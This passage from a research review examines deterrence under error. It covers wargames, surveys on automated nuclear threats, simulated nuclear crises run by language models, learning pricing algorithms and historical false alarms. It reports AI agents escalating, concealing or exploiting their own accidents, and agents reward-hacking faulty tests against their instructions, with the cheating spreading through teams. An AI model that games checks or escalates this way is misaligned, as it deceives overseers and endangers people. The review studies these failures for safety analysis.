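| Has the cyberweapon | 41% | 21% |
| Has the cyberweapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerable teams without a cyberweapon did not strike early, although many scholars had expected vulnerable states to do so before they lost the ability. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. The greater danger was overconfidence. The briefing described the cyberweapon and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. In the second crisis, over 30% of the teams without the cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

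Fear led people to strike in the button experiments, where pressing the button removed the threat for certain. A nuclear strike could bring retaliation, which may explain the apparent conflict between those experiments and this result. A team that thought it could disable the enemy's weapons was closer to the situation in the button experiments, which corresponds to a larger first-strike advantage in the standoff game.

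Vulnerability had a different effect that could make accidents more likely. Many vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by delegating the launch decision to junior commanders or automating it. One team ordered its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the enemy so. Under that rule, a software failure that looked like a cyberattack could start a nuclear war. The evidence comes largely from the teams' written plans. It shows that people under pressure may choose automation, but the game had no automated system whose reliability anyone could measure.

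The percentages also need some caution. The 115 teams were divided among four situations, so 21% is probably about six teams. Only 16% of players had nuclear expertise, and no opponent responded to their moves. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon more effective than a real one would probably be.

### Belief in automated threats

The teams that automated retaliation hoped it would also deter the enemy. The British surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia tested whether people find such threats convincing. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three of these surveys and expands on the authors' 2025 draft, *Out of the Loop*. In every version of the scenario, Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or aircraft. The automated version added that an AI system would launch the weapon and that Western intelligence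 had confirmed the system was on.

In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch after a NATO attack by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed such an attack rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

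The third survey was of members of parliament. Automating the threat made them more willing to back down, but no more convinced that it would be carried out. All 117 judged both versions, and on average they put the chance of a launch at about 39% in each. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that uncertainty about the machine may explain this, and that the politicians may also have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

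In the first survey, automation also raised respondents' estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO did not attack, by over 13 points. The perceived danger therefore rose by about as much whether NATO attacked or held back. Comparing the two risks would have given people no more reason to hold back than before, but opposition to an attack still grew. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could itself persuade people to back down. That fear would be a good reason to back down only if doing so led Russia to switch the system off.

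## Experiments with AI agents

An experiment on deterrence under error has to give agents a reason to hold back that depends on retaliation, and it has to include errors. Few experiments with AI agents do both. Simulated price wars between learning algorithms come closest. Simulated nuclear crises are a weaker test because most don't deliberately introduce errors. The main one that does introduce them also rewards escalation, so it provides little evidence about how accidents affect a stable peace.

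The work on crises began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which found that several language models escalated simulated conflicts.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

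When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The mildest nuclear-level action was a statement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. This report counts these accidents as malfunctions.

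Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, with 46 in total, or about 7% of all decisions. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but no model did, so the games cannot show whether an opponent would have believed such a message. Without one, opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". Some models also planned to take advantage of their own accidents. Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that this reputation would help it keep the territory it had gained.

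Payne sees a well-known human bias here, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. But the opponents may have assumed intent because it was the likelier explanation. Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Accidents affected at most 15% of nuclear-level choices, so most of Claude's surprises must have been deliberate, and an opponent that assumed so would usually have been right. GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded its announcements in only 9.9% of turns, so accidents could explain a much larger share of its surprises. An agent that rarely exceeds its announcements would have a better chance of persuading a rival that an attack was an accident.

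All-out nuclear attacks, the highest step of escalation, occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and GPT-5.2 launched the other two, each through a single accident. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below an all-out attack. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, three steps below, which it had described as "strictly limited to military targets".

In principle, the accident rule should have encouraged restraint. Only nuclear-level actions could go further than intended, which is the pattern Schelling's threat of an accidental war requires. If the models took this into account, it did not make them back down. Opponents de-escalated after only four of the 28 turns in which a model escalated to a tactical nuclear strike or beyond. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

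These results don't show how much difference the accidents made, because there were no matching games without them. The accident rates were also far higher than anyone would accept in a real weapon. Payne analysed what happened after 268 nuclear-level actions. If accidents had affected one action in a thousand, that many actions would have produced about 0.3 accidents on average, so the tournament would probably have had none.

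### Credible opponents

Payne also concludes that conflict sped up when two opponents found each other credible. The evidence comes from games in which each model played a copy of itself.

| Pair | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

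The two Claude players were highly credible and escalated quickly, and one won in seven turns. The two GPT-5.2 players were also highly credible, but in 40 turns neither went beyond saying it might use nuclear weapons. The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level soonest. These games show that credibility does not guarantee peace, but they do not show that it speeds up war, since each pair played only one game and each game used a different scenario.

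The effect of credibility depends on what an agent is credible about. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for doing what it said, but in games without a deadline it mostly said that it would hold back, and opponents took advantage. A reputation for restraint reassures a rival that fears attack, as in the standoff game, but does not deter one that wants to gain territory.

### What the games reward

In Payne's games, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. An all-out nuclear attack ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the standoff game, this would correspond to a first-strike advantage *g* above 1, at which restraint is not an equilibrium even without errors. Payne's tournament therefore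 shows how models behave when escalation is rewarded and accidents happen, but it does not test whether accidents can end a peace that both sides want to keep.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 learned restraint in training and that only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. Game theory offers a simpler explanation for at least some of the change. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so deterrence weakens as a deadline approaches. The deadline scenarios also described higher stakes, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

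League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. After Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided war again, without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

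This suggests that much of the escalation in such games may come from the goals that designers set. But each version had only a few runs, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell whether the goals or the freely worded moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing one feature at a time. They also warn that repetition alone cannot remove a model's biases. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier.

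Goals cannot be the whole explanation, because different models behave differently under the same rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened each other's cities within 16 turns, while the two GPT-5.2 players never fought a nuclear war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found similar variety on a much larger scale. They gave eight models thousands of versions of 151 scenarios written by experts, and asked each question five times. In half of the scenarios, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis.

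In these crises, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 2% of the time. The average share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised a model's share by at most eight percentage points.

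The benchmark measures how readily models recommend escalation. It does not measure deterrence, because it has no opponent. Its most useful result for the study of errors is how often a model gave different answers to the same question. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of crisis questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and the figure for DeepSeek was 42%. To a rival, such an agent would look much like one that trembles. These figures are not error rates, however, because the questions have no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the options before each run, which may have caused some of the variation. Consistency does not imply restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

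### How precise are language models?

In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), λ measures how strongly an agent favors actions with higher payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) estimated λ for several language models in two games in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In the first game, each player received a secret number from one to six and claimed to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earned points, but an opponent could challenge it and punish a bluff. The second game was a 15-round prisoner's dilemma.

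| Model | λ, bluffing game (95% interval) | λ, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | 0 |

The models were not choosing at random, although a λ of zero normally means that an agent is. Excluding blank answers, players held in 89–95% of rounds. Striking usually has the higher payoff under Pechon-Elkins and Chun's formula, and no positive λ can make an agent pick the worse of two actions nine times in ten. The zeros therefore show that the formula does not describe what the models were responding to.

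The λ values for the bluffing game are not much more reliable. Taken at face value, they imply that two such models could keep the peace in the standoff game only if each unit of payoff were worth between 8.5 and 18 points in the bluffing game. But the formula for the bluffing game uses different payoffs from those the models faced. Assuming that each model bluffs at a fixed rate also predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat λ as a summary of behaviour in one game, not as a measure of rationality.

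Behaviour also depended on wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways without changing its payoffs. When Claude Haiku had a low number, it bluffed 58–59% of the time under all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the rules came with a story about claims and challenges, and 65–67% when they did not. The story may not be the cause, because the descriptions also differed in how clearly they showed which claims were allowed.

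Some models in the same project used their whole allowance of text on hidden reasoning and returned a blank answer. The software then filled in a default move, which in the prisoner's dilemma was to strike. This happened in 78% of Kimi K2's decisions. The first version of the study wrongly described the result as clever timing by Kimi K2, an error corrected after a check of the original transcripts. For an automated deterrent, what the surrounding software does when a model fails to answer could matter as much as the model's judgement. A delay can start a war if the default is to strike, or leave an attack unanswered if the default is to hold.

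An even smaller change in wording can sharply reduce cooperation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of matching agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and varied only how they presented the character the agents should play. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version, but only 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive version of the same character.

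Part of the change came from the agents' reactions to each other. The new wording shifted GPT-5.2's behaviour by an average of 27 percentage points against four fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, and by 75 points when it played a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to the wording against copies of themselves, while DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly less so. The pattern resembles the feedback in QRE, where each side's errors give the other more reason to strike. The comparison with fixed opponents is imperfect because both agents in a pair were working from the new wording, and three of the four fixed strategies never reacted to the other player.

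These results are a problem for anyone who wants to certify an agent by measuring its error rate. A software update that only rearranges the agent's instructions could push it past the point at which restraint collapses.

### Apologies after a strike

Payne's models did not disclose their accidents. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models apologise. They told two copies of the same model the result of the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. Each copy saw the other's message before choosing its next move. The study covered four models and 8,640 pairs of decisions.

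After striking an opponent that had held, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised, and then held 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. The victims held only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini, so peace often failed to return even though the offender had held as promised. Claude Opus 4.8 held 73% of the time if it had apologised for its strike and 41% if it had not. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when it had been the victim. In the 30 such cases where it had no information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then both struck.

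In a second experiment, an agent could back its apology by taking over some of the victim's penalty points. The table shows what happened after one agent struck another that held.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average compensation | Both held in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 |
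| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 |

Compensation was associated with peace for two models and with renewed conflict for the other two. Claude had better results when it offered none, as both copies held after 9 of its 16 apologies without compensation. The models chose when to pay, so these figures do not establish what compensation caused. GPT-5.5 paid so consistently that it made almost no apologies without compensation to use as a comparison.

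The apologies resemble contrite tit for tat, in which an agent that strikes by mistake accepts one round of retaliation and then returns to peace. But Ufeoshi and colleagues told the offender that it had chosen to strike, so their experiment tests whether models follow an apology with restraint, not whether a victim will accept that an attack was a malfunction. It also shows that messages can introduce errors. In one exchange, two copies of Claude agreed to "cooperate" from then on by choosing the option that was actually the strike, and both then struck.

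### Algorithms that learn to punish

Economists have studied simpler agents that test deterrence better. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the previous period's prices, and updated its estimates with experience. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. After long training, they typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competing firms.

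High prices alone do not prove that the programs deterred each other, since they might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, which usually made the forced cut unprofitable. Both programs then gradually raised their prices again over the next few periods. The forced cut counts as a malfunction in the terms used here. The punishment could deter deliberate cuts, but it was temporary, so one error did not lead to a permanent price war.

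The same team added errors of perception in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021). They used a market like Green and Porter's, in which either cheating by a rival or weak demand can cause a low price. The programs again learned to keep prices up by starting price wars when the price fell. These wars were harshest at the start and then faded. Both weak demand and cheating set them off, as the theory predicts.

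These two studies meet both conditions for a test of deterrence under error, because retaliation gives each program a reason to hold back and the researchers can introduce an error and watch what follows. The programs also learn partly through errors. Each one tries random prices at first and does so less and less often, like a player whose trembles gradually disappear. This way of learning is the main reason for caution about applying the results elsewhere. The programs can make hundreds of thousands of mistakes while they learn how a rival will respond. Governments cannot learn nuclear deterrence that way, and even the pricing software that firms use may work differently.

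Restraint can also survive for reasons other than deterrence. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that learn how aggressively to use private information. They all earn more if they all hold back. When prices contained little random noise, the traders learned to punish one another for trading too much. When prices contained a lot of noise, the traders still held back, but because of a flaw in how they learned. A trader that lost money by chance after a large trade would rate large trades as bad, stop making them and so never discover its mistake.

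A program that holds back to avoid punishment looks the same as one that holds back because of a mistaken estimate until something changes. If the punishment disappears, the first will respond, but the second may keep holding back. The second may also suddenly start to attack after it retrains. Long periods of peace between automated agents are therefore weak evidence that deterrence is working. Forcing one agent to deviate, as Calvano and colleagues did, is a much better test.

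### Errors that agents share

All these experiments involve only a few agents at a time. In larger groups, agents may make the same mistake because they have the same instructions or copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams in which both could happen. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could dishonestly write code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

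Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% did so in the first round when they worked in teams of 4 or 16. Teammates could not have been copying each other, because the record of their work was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

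In later rounds, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submitted code. The record marked any code that passed the tests as accepted, so one successful cheat could serve as an example to the rest of the team.

Large teams are likely to include an agent whose cheating sets an example for the others. If agents cheat independently 7% of the time, a team of 16 has a 69% chance of including at least one that cheats. If they cheat 33% of the time, the chance is 99.8%. Testing each agent alone would miss most of this risk because it would leave out both the sentence in the team's instructions and the teammates' example.

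These experiments cast doubt on any safety calculation that treats the errors of several agents as independent, because one sentence in their shared instructions can push many of them toward the same error. The experiments do not test deterrence, since the agents were on the same side and faced no retaliation, and they concern bad decisions, not malfunctions or false alarms.

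## Observation: errors in nuclear warning and launch systems

Experiments cannot reproduce the stakes of a nuclear alarm, but armed forces have kept records of their own mistakes. Their missile warning systems have repeatedly given false alarms of attack, and in 2022 one nuclear-armed state accidentally fired a missile into another. None of these errors led to war, and the records help explain why and how much that outcome depended on people.

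### American alarms, 1977 to 1984

In the late 1970s, American satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground tracked objects that came over the horizon. The data went to NORAD, the American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. These three posts also received some sensor data directly. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

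When a sensor detected something, duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference*. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people. A *missile attack conference* would have added the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gave the US Senate counts of these conferences.

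| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

NORAD recorded 1,152 display conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1984, an average of 144 a year, with a peak of 255 in 1983. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five threat assessment conferences, a more serious kind, including one on 6 June 1980 that the Pentagon recorded as a display conference.

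Real missile launches triggered some alarms. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise, and the range of possible paths for one of them included part of North America. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes. Odom (1980) reported the episode to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

### Test data on a live display

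On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software under test on NORAD's computers, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Newspapers had blamed an operator for loading a training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

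Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Because the simulation was realistic, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. A Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

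By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. SAC did not raise the alert level of its nuclear forces.

Five weeks earlier, a less famous alarm had left less time to respond. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, about a missile that a submarine had apparently launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence". The rules required the duty officer to call in the defense secretary and other senior officials at once, but the officers hesitated.

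Hart and Goldwater attribute this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still unknown and that further investigation had made a falling object look less likely.

### A 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and looked normal, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

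On 28 May the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000, but nobody had time to act. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes the sequence of events on 3 June.

| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
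| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| Soon after | The Pentagon calls a display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's display falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. Officers quickly disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

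Ending the alert took much longer. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the fault returned, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The official diagnosis of random 2s does not obviously explain 9,000 missiles, or the six that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown also later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

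SAC's duty officer was following orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Brown explained that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air at all times, but now that they waited on the ground, they had to prepare to take off at every warning, however unlikely. After the June alarms, SAC changed the order so that under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

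### Sunlight on clouds

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, trace the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 to a likely sensor error. That year the Soviet Union had added satellites to its warning system, which could extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, one satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and the computer registered the glare as a missile launch. It then reported more launches, five in all.

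Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre that had to validate missile warnings. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that ground radars had detected nothing. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) reports that he judged the alarm false in less than five minutes.

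The computer alerted the General Staff automatically, and Petrov then told his superiors that the alarm was false. Popular accounts, such as the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), often credit him instead with preventing a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from them. He had no authority to launch anything, and several higher command posts would also have assessed the alarm. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. If everyone had believed the satellites, the General Staff would probably have gone no further than the preliminary command, which readied the missile forces for a launch order without giving one. That would have removed one barrier to a launch at a tense moment, so Petrov's judgement mattered even if it was not the last safeguard.

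The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so the same reflection could not dazzle both satellites.

### A research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Petrov's reasoning about small attacks would have been less useful in this case, because Russian planners had considered that a single missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a main attack.

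According to the Nuclear Museum, the scientists asked Norway's foreign ministry on 21 December to inform neighbouring countries of a launch between 15 January and 10 February, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. A Trident missile could have hit Moscow in about 15 minutes, and NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that President Yeltsin had ten minutes to decide. Radar operators tracked the rocket and determined within minutes that it was heading away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen.

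It is less clear whether Yeltsin had anything to decide. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He rates the danger at three out of ten.

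Podvig's version deserves more weight than Yeltsin's. Russia was fighting badly in Chechnya and gained from reminding the West of its nuclear weapons, and the commanders of the warning system were trying to keep control of it. The incident is good evidence that a warning can fail to get from a foreign ministry to a radar station, but not that a president nearly launched.

### The missile that India fired into Pakistan

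These cases were all errors of perception, but on 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a cruise missile during maintenance. The missile, which analysts identified as a BrahMos, flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers for not following procedures.

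Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The missile crashed within minutes of crossing the border, so by the time Pakistan's leaders had to choose a response, they knew it had done little damage and no others had followed. Waiting did not put their forces at risk. The two countries were not in a crisis, and a single unarmed missile made little sense as an opening attack.

In the terms of the standoff game, Pakistan lost very little from the accident and could respond like the lenient players in noisy laboratory games. India's admission probably helped to settle the matter, but it came too late to explain Pakistan's restraint in the first two days. Restraint would have been much harder if the missile had carried a live warhead, or if the same malfunction had happened during the fighting between the two countries in 2019.

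### From false alarms to false launches

The US records contain thousands of alarms and no mistaken launches, so the false-launch rate is far lower than the false-alarm rate. Because attacks are so rare, Bayes' rule implies that almost every alarm will be false, so safety depends on what happens after an alarm.

Suppose that a false alarm must get past three checks to cause a launch, and that each check misses one false alarm in a hundred. If the checks fail independently, one false alarm in a million gets through. At 144 false alarms a year, the yearly risk of a false launch is 0.014%, or one launch in about 7,000 years. If a shared fault also defeats all three checks at once for one false alarm in 100,000, the yearly risk rises to 0.16%, eleven times as high, and improving the individual checks would barely reduce it.

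The alarm of November 1979 shows how easy it is to overcount independent checks. All four command posts saw the same attack because the same computer had sent them the data, so their agreement was not further evidence that the attack was real. The independent evidence came from sensors whose data did not pass through that computer. In June 1980 the fault was easier to spot because it affected each post differently, and it would have been more convincing if it had affected them all in the same way.

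People's expectations can also be a shared cause of failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical of the warning from the start. In a crisis, officers at every post may expect an attack, and their separate judgements will then provide less protection against a false alarm.

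### What 75 years without an accidental war can show

Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in the roughly 75 years since, no accident has started a nuclear war. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of 75 years without one is (1 − *p*)^75. This falls to 5% when *p* is 3.9%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly risk is about 4%.

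| Yearly risk | Chance of 75 years without an accidental war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 4% | 5% |
| 7% | 0.4% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 7% a year but barely helps to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Over a century, an annual risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of war, while 0.1% gives a 10% chance. The 7% bound is also far above the 0.2% limit beyond which automatic retaliation was no longer worthwhile in the earlier example.

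Counting alarms instead of years does not lower the upper bound on the yearly risk. If 1,152 possible threats produced no launches, the 95% upper bound is 0.26% per alarm. At 144 alarms a year, that is a yearly risk of up to 31%, the same bound as for eight years without a war. The more serious alarms provide even less evidence. None of the four threat assessment conferences became a missile attack conference, but the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one would is 53%.

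Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, modelled the steps from alarm to launch. Their 90% range for the yearly risk runs from roughly 0.02% to 7%, a factor of about 350. The range is wide because the model multiplies the rate of serious false alarms, which is fairly well known, by the chance that leaders would launch in response, which is not. No leader has ever done so, so that chance can only be assumed or given an upper bound. The estimate also depends on whether leaders would believe a false alarm at any time or only in a crisis. The absence of such a war so far is a reason to doubt the top of the range, but it is almost no help in judging the bottom.

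These calculations treat every year alike, although warning systems, arsenals and tensions have all changed. The record also comes from systems in which people made the launch decision, so it cannot be used to bound the risk from a system in which that decision is automated.

Survivorship bias makes the record even less informative. If an accidental war would have left nobody to study the question, everyone who studies it will find a history without one, whatever the risk was. The size of this effect depends on how many people such a war would leave. One way of correcting for it raises the upper bound from 3.9% to 4.8% if a war would leave half as many people in a position to ask, and to 6.8% if it would leave a tenth as many. Philosophers disagree about whether to make such a correction.

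The known near misses are a minimum, because some alarms were kept secret and others were never recorded. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012, when the National Security Archive published documents about it. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Much less is known about Soviet and Russian alarms. The known incidents may also over-represent the ones that ended well enough for officials to talk about.

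### Safeguards that cause accidents

The officials responsible for the American system found the record reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false information and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown had written much the same about November 1979. But GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

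In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues more generally that some accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts interact closely, and that added safeguards can create new ways to fail. After a failure, officials blame a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. Sagan also points out that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

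The June 1980 alarms fit well with the argument that safeguards can fail or add to the danger. NORAD sent test messages to make its communications more reliable, but their format allowed one faulty chip to generate false warnings of a mass attack. The program meant to catch the error failed, and a conference meant to calm the situation led to another aircraft taking off.

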